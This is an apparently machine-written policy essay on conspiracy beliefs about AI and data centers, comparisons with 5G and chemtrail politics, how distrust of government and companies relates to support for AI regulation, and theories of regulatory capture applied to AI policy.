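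Twelve percent agreed that the US government was mandating compact fluorescent light bulbs because they make people more obedient. Among registered voters, 17 percent believed that the media or the government adds mind-controlling technology to television signals. Twenty-three percent of adults thought somebody was covering up the dangers of 5G mobile networks, and 35 percent thought a single group secretly rules the world. Fifty-two percent agreed that the richest one percent control the government and the economy for their own benefit, though that claim doesn't involve secrecy and is closer to an anti-elite attitude than to belief in a plot. Agreement with an accusation about AI could probably fall anywhere in this range, depending on how far-fetched the accusation was.

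Uscinski and colleagues found little sign that conspiracy beliefs are spreading, although many journalists and politicians have claimed that they are. They repeated word for word 37 survey questions that pollsters had asked between 1966 and 2020. Belief had risen significantly for six, fallen for 15 and stayed about the same for 16, with an average fall of nearly five points. In six European countries, they made 35 comparisons between 2016 and 2018 and found one increase and seven decreases. Americans' general tendency to see secret plots showed no significant trend between 2012 and 2021.

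Their method may make declines easier to find than increases. Pollsters usually start asking about a theory when it is in the news, so a later poll is likely to come after the theory's peak. The data also end in May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT's release, so they can't rule out a rise since then. But the results are a reason not to assume that the recent growth in worry about AI reflects growth in conspiracy thinking. More likely, people already inclined to see plots now include AI in them, while many of the newly worried have other concerns, such as their jobs.

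### Stories about the industry, and one the industry tells

The idea that COVID-19 vaccines contained tiny chips for a global surveillance system, which Stein and colleagues mention, has become associated with AI but predates chatbots. In polls by Uscinski and colleagues, support for a version of this idea, that the coronavirus was being used to install tracking devices in people's bodies, fell from 18 percent in June 2020 to 12 percent in May 2021.

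A newer conspiracy belief holds that companies are building AI to eliminate jobs so that citizens will depend on a universal basic income. Benjamin Dow, a professor who studies conspiracy beliefs, describes it in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms*. Parts of it are close to the truth. Several AI executives have predicted large job losses, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has paid for research on basic income. But they did these things in public, and a company can profit from software that replaces workers without wanting anyone to become dependent. The leading companies and their investors also fight constantly over regulation, as they did in September 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a shared plan. Dow considers it reasonable to suspect AI companies of hiding information or serving themselves, and sees a problem only when someone will accept no explanation except a secret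 plot.

Some wealthy supporters of AI have their own conspiracy theory, that China is behind local opposition to data centers. In May 2026 Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, said the opposition was "not organic and local" and blamed "foreign-sourced dark money" for some of it, according to NPR's June report *The theory taking the rich by storm* (WNYC). The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that the Chinese Communist Party might be funding a campaign.

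Kevin O'Leary, a television personality and investor, was backing Stratos, a planned data center campus in Utah that would have covered 40,000 acres. He said an investigation of internet addresses had found two Chinese "cells" in the state. One was Alliance for a Better Utah, a nonprofit that he accused of receiving millions of dollars. NPR checked the group's tax documents and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to earlier years. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) recounts that O'Leary first called the evidence irrefutable and later said there was none. He now faces a defamation lawsuit.

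Foreign accounts have in fact joined the argument over AI and data centers. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* reports that the company banned a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that wrote social media comments blaming data centers for higher electricity prices. OpenAI named the operation "Data Center Bandwagon." Of 200,000 accounts that X suspected of belonging to Chinese influence operations, it found about 200 posting on AI and energy policy, according to Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026). Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that Facebook pages run from Bangladesh have posed as local American ones, including "Indiana Life," which has 44,000 followers.

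This shows that foreigners are trying to exploit the issue, but not that they caused the opposition or even enlarged it much. The 200 accounts are one in a thousand of those X suspected, so their operators can't have made data centers a priority. Ben Nimmo, who leads threat investigations at OpenAI, said that the debate existed before the accounts joined it and that there was no sign they had succeeded. OpenAI's finding is more convincing because the company needs data centers and would benefit from blaming China for the protests. Darren Linvill, who tracks online influence campaigns at Clemson University, had also found little but couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers.

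The most detailed case for foreign influence comes from Alethea, a company that sells analysis of online threats. It found pro-Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts and media outlets discussing American data centers, and warned of stalled permits and "radicalized opposition". Richards found that nearly all of Alethea's examples repeated the work of American journalists and researchers, often for audiences outside the United States. One was thermal footage that the American broadcaster PBS had already aired. Alethea told Richards that it didn't try to measure impact in its analysis, and that to suggest otherwise "would be dishonest".

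In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley accepts that China has a motive for slowing American construction but says the alarming claims about data centers can always be traced to American sources. Masley thinks some of those claims are wrong or exaggerated, but that Americans made the errors without foreign help. In Ford School's *Green*, University of Michigan researcher Ben Green says residents see noise, water use and little local benefit, along with profits for technology billionaires. WNYC cites a Gallup poll in which 71 percent of Americans opposed building data centers in their communities. The foreign accounts found so far are a very poor explanation for a majority that size.

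The foreign-influence theory therefore resembles the surveillance statement in Zhao's scale, since both add a claim of secret direction, for which the evidence is thin, to a documented fact. Many of the theory's supporters have money in AI, and it lets them dismiss opponents without answering them. Dow notes that President Trump similarly called efforts to restrict AI and data centers a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. Not everyone in the industry finds the theory attractive. According to Il Foglio's *What if China were entirely to blame for the data centres?* (2026), the investor Chamath Palihapitiya blames AI companies for talking to the public in jargon and gloomy predictions, and sees data centers as a symbol of an elite profiting from AI.

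### The 5G fires of 2020

Two earlier conspiracy theories about technology show how differently such beliefs can fare in politics. In early 2020, people online began to claim that radio waves from 5G masts caused COVID-19 or helped it to spread. That April, arsonists in Britain set fire to dozens of phone masts, some of which didn't carry 5G. One of the damaged masts served an emergency hospital in Birmingham. Strangers threatened and abused telephone engineers in the street. Masts also burned in the Netherlands.

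The psychologists Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 Britons that year for *Pylons ablaze*. People who believed the theory tended to be angrier, and angrier people were more willing to justify attacks on masts and to say they might take part in something similar. The survey can't prove that belief led to violence, but its results are consistent with the attacks that took place.

But the arsonists did not change government policy. British ministers and the health service's medical leaders called the theory linking 5G to the virus dangerous nonsense, the broadcasting regulator sanctioned a television channel over an interview with a prominent conspiracy theorist, and a court in Liverpool jailed a man for three years for burning a mast. In July 2020 the government said it would go ahead with looser planning rules for masts in England, which took effect in 2022. It also ordered phone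 companies to remove equipment made by the Chinese firm Huawei from 5G networks by the end of 2027. That was a major change in 5G policy, but the reasons were national security and American sanctions, not the virus.

The belief that 5G spread the coronavirus was never very widespread, at least in the United States. Uscinski and colleagues found that 11 percent of Americans held it in June 2020 and 7 percent in May 2021. The broader suspicion that someone is covering up the dangers of 5G was two or three times as common. Some governments did act on concern about health risks, which doesn't require belief in a cover-up or a link to the virus. New Hampshire set up a state commission on the health effects of 5G in 2019, and the Swiss canton of Geneva adopted a moratorium.

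### "Chemtrails" and the weather bans

The white lines behind high-flying aircraft are condensation trails, which form when water vapor in the exhaust freezes. Since the late 1990s, some people have believed that these trails are "chemtrails", chemicals that the government or another powerful group secretly sprays to control the weather or people's minds. In a 2016 survey by Christine Shearer and colleagues, 76 of 77 atmospheric scientists said they had seen no evidence of a secret spraying program.

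In 2024 Tennessee banned releasing substances into the air to affect temperature, weather or the intensity of sunlight. The act doesn't mention chemtrails, but the bill's preamble said it was documented that the federal government, or others acting for it, might experiment with such releases over the state.

Florida went further in 2025. It replaced a decades-old licensing system for weather modification with a ban, and made violations a felony punishable by up to five years in prison and fines of up to $100,000. Officials must give the public a way to report suspected violations, and public airports must tell the state about any aircraft equipped to modify the weather. The bill's sponsor, Senator Ileana Garcia, told colleagues that legislators regularly received complaints about condensation trails, and presented the reporting system as a way to separate fact from fiction. The law therefore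 came fairly directly from constituents' complaints about something that wasn't happening.

Both laws cover some real activities. Several western states pay for cloud seeding, in which aircraft or ground generators release particles to increase rain or snow. Scientists have also proposed cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight with particles high in the atmosphere. In 2022 and 2023, a small company called Make Sunsets released balloons containing sulfur dioxide to do this. In June 2023, the White House published a report on how the government might research the idea. A legislator could vote for a ban because of these projects without believing in chemtrails.

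### Why only one of them became law

The number of believers doesn't explain the difference very well. In a 2016 national survey, Dustin Tingley and Gernot Wagner found that about 10 percent of Americans considered the chemtrail theory completely true and another 20 to 30 percent considered it somewhat true. Their combined share is far larger than the share who ever blamed 5G for the coronavirus. But it is not much larger than the share who thought someone was hiding the dangers of 5G, especially since many chemtrail believers were only half convinced.

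The harm each restriction would have caused is a better explanation. Restricting 5G would have hurt large phone companies and their customers when lockdowns had made people dependent on their phones and internet connections. Tennessee and Florida had no significant weather-modification business to protect from a ban. The people with the most to lose were researchers who might someday want to run an experiment there, and they have few votes. Utah and Idaho pay for cloud seeding to increase their snowpack, so a ban would leave their water users worse off. If states like these passed a ban anyway, this explanation would look weaker.

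The wording of the weather bans also mattered because it let believers and skeptics vote for the same text. Legislators only had to oppose spraying chemicals into the sky, which was easy to do. A law against 5G on the grounds that it spread a virus would have required them to endorse a claim that nearly every scientist rejected.

Chemtrail believers also had allies in office and more legislatures to approach. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, publicly encouraged state bans on geoengineering in 2025, whereas British ministers dismissed the 5G theory as soon as it led to fires. An American activist can take a bill to 50 state legislatures and needs only one to pass it. The same activist would have struggled to stop a 5G mast, even in a sympathetic town, because the federal Telecommunications Act of 1996 bars local governments from rejecting masts over the effects of radio emissions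 that meet federal limits. Two cases can't show which of these advantages was decisive, though the low cost and the flexible wording were probably necessary.

Frontier AI companies look more like phone companies than like the owners of a few weather balloons, because they have money, hundreds of millions of users and allies in government. A bill based only on a supposed plot to enslave humanity would therefore probably fail. Restrictions on data centers have a better chance, because a voter who believes in a plot and a neighbor worried about electricity bills can support the same moratorium.

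The theory that China directs the opposition to data centers already has some of the political advantages that the 5G theory lacked. A cabinet secretary has endorsed part of it. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, asked for a briefing on whether the government had evidence of Chinese influence in the data center debate. It was a fair question, and the following week OpenAI announced that it had banned the accounts behind "Data Center Bandwagon". But Congress could also investigate the finances of local activist groups with almost no burden on the AI industry, and members who doubt the theory could still vote for a bill against foreign interference.

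## Whether distrust makes people want more regulation or less

People who think AI companies are reckless have a reason to want rules for them. But if they also think the government is incompetent or corrupt, they have a reason to oppose those rules, because the government would have to write and enforce them. At least a quarter of American adults hold both opinions, by Pew's figures. How much they distrust companies and the government isn't enough to predict whether they will support a new AI law.

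Economists have met a similar puzzle when comparing countries, since people with bad governments often want more government, not less.

### Why people want rules from officials they distrust

In *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), Aghion, Algan and two other economists compared up to 57 countries and found that those where people trusted one another less required more steps to open a business legally. Differences in distrust accounted for about a third of the variation in the number of steps. The pattern also held for distrust of companies and of civil servants.

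In their model, families raise children to be either civic or uncivic. A civic person who starts a business harms nobody, while an uncivic one pollutes, sells dangerous goods or cheats. Each business produces something worth between 0 and 1, or a half on average. Each uncivic business also does more than 1 in damage, so society would be better off without it.

People then vote on whether entrepreneurs should need official permission. Officials come from the same population as everyone else and can't tell which applicants are civic. A civic official turns everyone down because the possible damage is too great. An uncivic official sells permission for a bribe of one half, the most profitable amount, because a higher bribe would drive away too many applicants. Civic applicants refuse to pay, and uncivic ones pay only if their business will produce more than the bribe.

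This is a bad way to regulate because it keeps out every honest business, and the only ones that open belong to dishonest people who have bribed a dishonest official. It may still be worthwhile, because it also keeps out at least half of the dishonest businesses. If *a* is the share of civic people and *e* is the damage done by each uncivic business, society's net output is 1/2 − (1 − *a*)*e* without the rule and (1 − *a*)²/2 × (3/4 − *e*) with it. These formulas leave out a tiny bonus for civic entrepreneurs that the economists use to break ties. The table shows the results for *e* = 2, a value chosen for illustration.

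| Share of people who are civic | Net output without the rule | Net output with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −0.16 |
| 0% | −1.50 | −0.63 |

With these numbers, voters are better off with the rule when the civic share is below about 73 percent. When nobody is civic, every official takes bribes, but the rule still cuts society's loss by more than half. Controls strict enough to stop the remaining businesses would help voters even more, because they would bring the loss to zero. Voters who know their government is corrupt can therefore still reasonably ask for more regulation.

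The model also has a feedback loop, so a country can get stuck with either a civic or an uncivic majority. When most people are civic, there is no rule and no opportunity to take bribes, so parents have no reason to raise uncivic children. When most are uncivic, the rule makes dishonesty profitable, and the next generation is more dishonest and wants the rule even more.

Surveys of individuals support part of this account. Aghion and colleagues used answers from tens of thousands of people, who placed themselves on a ten-point scale from wanting people to provide for themselves to wanting the government to take more responsibility. Those with no confidence in major companies were about 0.2 points closer to the government end than other people in their country. Having no confidence in civil servants made almost no difference. On this evidence, distrust of business raises demand for government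 only slightly, and distrust of officials doesn't reduce it.

In former communist countries, distrust of the government was associated with wanting more state control. People who distrusted it were about three percentage points more likely to say that a planned economy could sometimes be preferable to a market one. People who distrusted foreign companies were about eight points more likely to say so. However, the survey took place in 2006, and some respondents may have distrusted their post-communist governments but thought well of the communist ones.

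The pattern across countries doesn't hold among poor ones. The economists attribute this partly to former communist states that had not yet settled into either condition.

### What people expect a captured regulator to do

The model's conclusion depends on the assumption that corrupt officials charge every applicant, so that even a thoroughly corrupt system deters many harmful businesses. This assumption may not fit AI, where critics of regulation worry that the largest companies will capture the regulator. A captured regulator might approve everything those companies do.

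A small example, for illustration only, shows how much this matters. Suppose a voter supports a rule if

p × h × (1 − k) > c

where p is the chance that a company is reckless, h is the harm it would then do, k is the chance that companies capture the regulator, and c is the cost of the rule. Let p be 0.6, h be 100 and c be 20. If the voter puts the chance of capture at 0.3, the expected benefit is 42, and the voter supports the rule. If the chance is 0.8, the benefit falls to 12, and the voter opposes it. Support ends when k reaches two-thirds.

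More distrust of companies doesn't easily make up for this much distrust of the regulator. Even if the voter becomes certain that the company is reckless (p = 1), a k of 0.8 leaves the benefit at 20, which only equals the cost. Lowering the rule's cost to 10 works better, because the original voter would then support it despite expecting capture.

The formula assumes that a captured regulator prevents no harm. The next table varies that assumption and keeps p and h the same. In the last row, capture also creates 30 units of new harm, for example by shutting out safer competitors.

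| What a captured regulator does | Benefit if k = 0.3 | Benefit if k = 0.8 | Support ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still prevents half the harm | 51 | 36 | Never |
| Prevents no harm | 42 | 12 | k = 0.67 |
| Prevents no harm and adds 30 | 33 | −12 | k = 0.44 |

The first row is close to the case Aghion and colleagues describe, where people want the rule no matter how corrupt they think officials are. The last row is close to what David Sacks and other investors fear. Two voters who distrust the government equally can therefore disagree about regulation, because one expects a bad regulator to be lax and the other expects it to do damage.

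### Support for slowing or banning AI in the United States

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) tested how trust relates to support for AI restrictions in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. They used a survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, matched to the census on age, income, education and other characteristics. Three questions measured support for slowing AI down through public campaigns or government regulation, and three measured support for banning AI smarter than humans, data centers large enough to train it, and sentient AI.

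The researchers then estimated how support varied with each of three kinds of trust, controlling for the other two and for age, gender, politics and several other characteristics. A second analysis also controlled for how dangerous people thought AI was. The table shows the change in support, in standard deviations, when each attitude rises by one standard deviation, roughly the distance from the middle of the sample to the top sixth.

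| Attitude | Slowing AI | Banning advanced AI | Slowing, with perceived risk equal | Banning, with perceived risk equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.11 | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be chance) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.37 | −0.39 | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | – | – | 0.49 | 0.59 |

People who trusted the government more were more likely to support restrictions, and people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. Both results fit the simple version of the puzzle, but they are harder to reconcile with Aghion and colleagues' finding that distrust of civil servants had almost no relationship with demand for government.

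The way Bullock and colleagues measured trust in government may explain some of the difference. Only one of their three questions mentioned trust, and it asked about governments as one of the "parts" of AI systems. The other two asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI and to enforce the rules effectively. People who answer no are doubting that regulation would work, which is close to a high k in the voter's formula. When the researchers used only the question about trust, the relationship shrank from 0.23 to 0.09 for slowing AI and from 0.20 to 0.09 for bans. Believing that regulation can work seems to matter more than trusting the government.

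The table could also mislead a politician, because it compares people who differ in one kind of trust but are alike in the others. In practice, people who said they trusted the government more also tended to trust AI companies more (a correlation of 0.68, using the single question about trusting government). Without any adjustment, people who trusted the government less were more likely to support restrictions. Trust in government had a correlation of −0.28 with support for slowing AI and −0.20 with support for bans.

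The estimates in the table show why. If someone is one standard deviation less trusting than average of the government, AI companies and AI technology, their distrust of the government lowers their predicted support for slowing AI by 0.23, but the other two kinds of distrust raise it by 0.64. The net increase is 0.41 for slowing AI and 0.30 for bans. A person who distrusts all three is therefore more likely than average to favor restrictions, at least when the survey questions don't specify who would carry them out.

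These totals may be too high if fear of AI, rather than distrust, drives support. With perceived risk held constant, the same person's predicted support for slowing AI rises by only 0.16, and support for bans hardly changes. But that adjustment may remove too much, since distrusting a company is one reason to think its products are dangerous.

### A seven-country experiment on who should regulate

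A later study found much weaker links between trust and support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. When asked whether AI requires regulation, respondents gave an average answer of 5.3 on a seven-point scale, and 5.4 in the United States.

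Neither trust in technology companies nor trust in government had a statistically significant relationship with these answers, once the researchers accounted for country, age, education, perceived risk and several other factors. An alternative analysis, which only separated people who agreed from everyone else, also found no significant relationship for trust in government. But it found that people with high trust in technology companies were slightly more likely to say AI needs regulation, the opposite of what one would expect from the American survey.

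Lundgren and Tallberg also ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals whose features vary at random. Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal was meant to strengthen either people's safety or technological innovation. Its developers were either government authorities or technology firms, and it applied either nationally or internationally.

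People in the experiment were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety, but only about 3 points more likely if the government wrote it instead of technology firms. In the United States, the figures were 17 and 3 points. Most people in the experiment seem to have cared much more about a rule's purpose than about who wrote it.

The preference for government was also less stable. It didn't appear for workplace AI, and Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. Participants answered three questions about one area, such as policing, before moving on to the next. Their preference for government was 3 to 4 points stronger in the second and third areas than in the first, which implies it was close to zero when they first considered the question. The preference for safety didn't change significantly.

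Trust made more difference to this choice of regulator than to whether people wanted regulation. Participants who trusted their government preferred it over companies more strongly than those who didn't. Those who trusted technology companies preferred government less strongly, but still slightly favored it. Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned these comparisons in advance, but other research has found a similar pattern. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) describes a study by David and colleagues in which Americans with more trust in technology corporations preferred more self-regulation by companies.

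Social position also mattered. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had a degree-level education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The first group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker, and its preference for government authority was 8.6 points stronger. This could mean that less privileged people are more wary of government regulators, but part of the gap may reflect nationality rather than status. High earners made up 48 percent of the Indian sample, 35 percent of the Chinese sample and 13 percent of the American sample. Respondents in India and China had the weakest preference for safety, and those in China had the strongest preference for government authority.

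### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason is that they asked about different things. "AI requires regulation" is easy to agree with, whatever one thinks of AI companies, because several of their leaders say so. A ban on AI smarter than humans would stop those companies from doing what they were founded to do. A person who trusts the companies could want regulation and oppose the ban without contradiction.

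The questions about government differed too. Lundgren and Tallberg asked how much confidence people had in their government in general, while Bullock and colleagues mostly asked whether governments could regulate AI. Many people may have no confidence in a president or prime minister but expect a technical agency to do its job.

Trust in government may also have come to mean something different for Americans over time. In 2023, trusting the federal government meant trusting the Biden administration, which was preparing its executive order on AI. By December 2025, it meant trusting the Trump administration, which relied heavily on companies regulating themselves. Biden's supporters might want more regulation and Trump's supporters less, which would weaken any lasting link between trust and support for regulation. But Americans were only about a seventh of the later sample, so this can't explain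 the whole result. Opposite relationships in different countries could also have canceled each other out.

None of these surveys can show that changing people's trust would change their support for regulation. Lundgren and Tallberg randomly assigned the features of their proposals, so they can conclude that a safety purpose made people more likely to choose a proposal, but they did not randomly assign participants' levels of trust. People who already want AI slowed down may come to distrust companies that refuse to slow down, and a frightening incident could both damage trust and increase demand for rules.

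Political loyalty could also affect both distrust and support for regulation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analyzed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on which side people voted for and whether they thought the European Union's AI rules were adequate. The survey didn't measure trust directly, so it can't show whether trust would still matter after accounting for politics.

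Aghion and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which regulation can also change trust. After communist governments fell and state control loosened, 81 percent of households in those countries reported that corruption had grown. Distrust of civil servants rose about 12 points more there between 1990 and 2000 than in the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD. The economists acknowledge that cause is hard to isolate, because almost anything that shaped a country's trust, such as its legal tradition, may also have shaped its regulation directly.

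An official designing an AI agency therefore can't use the figure of 0.23 to forecast how much support a more trustworthy agency would win. The gain might be smaller or larger than the figure suggests. A better test would give randomly chosen voters evidence that an AI inspector is independent of the companies, then measure their trust in the inspector and their support for the law.

### What distrust does to the choice of climate policy

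Climate policy researchers have looked more closely at which kinds of rules distrustful people accept. As with AI, many more people worry about climate change than support costly action. In surveys from 23 European countries, three-quarters of people believed in climate change and its dangers, but only about a third supported higher taxes on fossil fuels, according to Umeå University's *Political distrust a major barrier to climate action*. Malcolm Fairbrother, one of the researchers, considers political distrust a more serious barrier to action than climate denial.

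A later study, *How do Europeans want to fight climate change?* (Fairbrother, Johansson Sevä and Kulin, 2025), surveyed people in Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden about 16 policies. About 6,000 people took part, according to Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025). Regulations, such as efficiency requirements for cars and buildings, were relatively popular. Opinion was more mixed on subsidies and bans, and environmental taxes were generally the least popular.

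People who distrusted politicians were less supportive of most of the policies. To find out why, the researchers randomly gave participants different versions of the same policies, some of which implied higher costs. People with low trust reacted most strongly to the differences. Fairbrother told Uppsala University that they are more likely to overestimate what climate policies will cost, which he thinks explains the particularly low support for carbon taxes. In the voter's formula, distrust of the government would then raise the expected cost, c, as well as the expected chance of capture, k.

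This study has an advantage over the AI surveys because the researchers varied the costs themselves. It still can't show that distrust made people sensitive to cost. People with low trust may also have lower incomes, for example, and so have more reason to worry about prices.

*Political trust and climate policy choice* reports another experiment, a conjoint study in Germany, that found no evidence of such an effect. It tested a prediction, published in advance, that people with more political trust would be more willing to choose policies that were costly, uncertain or run by the government. The method may be part of the reason for the result, since participants had to choose one of the policies even if they distrusted the government enough to reject both. But the result is still a reason not to assume that trust always changes which policy people prefer.

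People may also oppose taxes for reasons unrelated to trust. *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments* (Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues, 2026) reports a nationally representative US survey experiment in which participants preferred environmental standards to pollution taxes and tradable permits, even when the environmental benefits were the same. Their preferences reflected how they expected the policies to affect their electricity bills. Standards also cost money, but the cost is less visible because no one receives a bill for it, and even a voter who trusts the government completely could overlook it.

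Researchers could learn more by separating the reasons for distrust. Kitt, Axsen and colleagues, in *The role of trust in citizen acceptance of climate policy*, surveyed 1,552 Canadians in 2019 about a carbon tax, electric-car subsidies and three regulations. They asked separately whether people thought the government was competent, was honest and shared their values. A comparable AI survey could show whether opponents of a new agency expect it to be incompetent, dishonest or guided by values they don't share.

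If the European pattern carries over to AI, distrust of the government should least reduce support for rules whose costs fall on companies and are hard for the public to see. Mandatory safety tests fit that description, much like efficiency standards for cars. A distrustful public would be less likely to support a tax on AI services, even if it cost the same companies the same amount. The effect on support for a slowdown is harder to predict. A voter waiting for AI to produce a new cancer drug would see a slowdown as a large sacrifice, while one who expects to lose a job to AI might see it as no sacrifice at all.

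## The charge of regulatory capture

A voter who wants to restrain AI companies may still oppose a new law if she expects the companies to capture the regulator. Opponents of AI regulation can therefore weaken support for a rule by arguing that the companies want it. They have made this argument about major proposals since 2023, but the economic theory they draw on supports only part of it.

### Why an industry might want regulation

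Economists once tended to explain regulation as the government's attempt to fix what markets do badly, such as limiting pollution. But in 1971 George Stigler of the University of Chicago argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" that every industry has a reason to try to use the state's power to forbid, compel, tax and pay. A subsidy would attract newcomers to share it, so established firms often prefer rules that keep newcomers out. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which hadn't admitted a new major airline since its creation in 1938.

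Stigler also studied the limits that American states placed on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads, but farmers needed them to move crops. The limits were looser in states where farmers owned more trucks, and in states where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so had less to fear from trucks. They were also looser in states with better roads, which is consistent with officials trying to protect the roads. The limits seem to have reflected both lobbying and the public interest.

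Stigler's explanation for how companies can win against far more numerous voters came from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that small groups find it easier to organize (ProMarket, 2021). If a rule costs 100 million customers a dollar each and gives the money to five companies, each company gains $20 million. That would pay for a lot of lobbying, while no customer loses enough to bother complaining.

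In "The Theory of Economic Regulation", Stigler concluded that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article. Even an admiring ProMarket essay lists overclaiming first among the article's five main weaknesses. Stigler himself accepted that governments sometimes impose regulation on an industry that doesn't want it.

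Twelve years later, Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explained how rules that serve private interests win public support. Yandle named the theory after two groups that supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays. As Lee retells it in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, the Baptists thought drinking on the Sabbath was evil, and the bootleggers wanted their legal competitors closed for the day. The bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get a ban passed, but politicians could defend one on the Baptists' moral grounds. The two groups never had to meet, so the theory doesn't require a conspiracy. In a passage quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), Yandle wrote that industry and labor want "protection from competition, from technological change, and from losses".

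The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies this theory to AI. It casts safety advocates, many of whom it considers sincere, as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. Competition gives the companies a motive. According to the institute, the quality-adjusted price of generative AI has fallen by about 80 percent since 2023, and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead. But the institute gives no example of an AI company obtaining a rule that shut out a rival. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also argues against a central AI regulator, says that technology companies have rarely lobbied for that kind of protection in recent decades. It adds that the regulator would face pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers, schools and the healthcare industry.

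### How officials come to share an industry's view

Companies can capture a regulator without bribing anyone. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. By this definition, lobbying that produces a good law isn't capture, and neither is a bad law that officials came up with themselves. The researchers interviewed AI policy experts, who described several ways companies gain influence.

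One way companies might capture regulators is through their control of information. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when technology changes fast, companies know much more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which is true of AI. Officials who know they lack expertise consult experts, many of whom work for the companies. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies prefer to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating the military with its own statistics. Companies can also withhold information. One expert noted that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models.

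Officials' career prospects can also give the industry influence over regulation. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, took a policy job at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. In France, Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, joined the AI startup Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from requirements in the European Union's AI Act. One expert predicted that companies would compete to hire whoever wrote the first American AI rules. An official who expects such an offer has a reason to stay on good terms with the industry, even if no company ever mentions a job.

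Officials may also absorb an industry's outlook because they admire the people in it. An expert at a European think tank said politicians like to be seen with "the cool tech CEO". Another said that executives who opposed regulation dismissed outside experts as outdated and claimed that anyone who really understood AI wouldn't fear it. By September 2026 several of the best-known AI builders were saying the opposite, so admiration for them could now push officials toward stricter rules.

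### Rules that are too strict and rules that are too weak

Stigler mostly had in mind strict rules that favor established firms. If an AI license required $10 million in tests and paperwork, a company that spends $1 billion training a model could easily afford it, but a startup with $15 million might have to close.

A captured government can also produce rules that are too weak, or none at all. It might exempt certain companies, let the industry regulate itself, or pass a demanding law and not enforce it. During negotiations over the EU's AI Act, companies tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and to raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. Both changes would have left fewer models under the strictest rules.

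The two kinds of capture need opposite remedies. If large companies have obtained a rule that overburdens small ones, legislators should simplify it or exempt the small ones. If large companies have weakened the rule, legislators should close the exemptions and fund more inspectors. Legislators can't tell which remedy to use just from the claim that the industry has captured AI policy.

A single company can also push for both stricter and weaker rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. Documents made public the following month showed that OpenAI had urged EU officials in 2022 not to treat its general-purpose systems as high-risk. This gave evidence both to critics who accused OpenAI of wanting strict rules and to those who accused it of wanting weak ones.

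### What researchers have found about AI

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most of these experts worried about weak rules. In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, where companies shape which problems and solutions officials discuss, as an important source of industry influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in ten, and the management of information in nine.

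Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of them doubted it was happening. One said that barriers to entry don't matter much when a training run costs a billion dollars, because few startups could afford one anyway. The other said that AI companies weren't trying to protect their products from competitors because they had yet to turn them into successful businesses. This second reason no longer holds. Olson reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was expected to seek a valuation of $2 trillion in its share sale, and a company worth that much has a lot to lose to competitors.

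Seventeen interviews can show which kinds of influence experts worry about, but not how much influence companies have. The researchers chose the experts partly through referrals and excluded anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They also showed each expert a list of possible mechanisms, which may have prompted some of the answers. Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy.

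Figures on lobbying support the concern about unequal access. According to a count cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120 percent in 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of them. That year, 77 percent of senior European Commission officials' registered meetings on AI were with industry. These figures don't cover what the lobbyists asked for or whether they got it.

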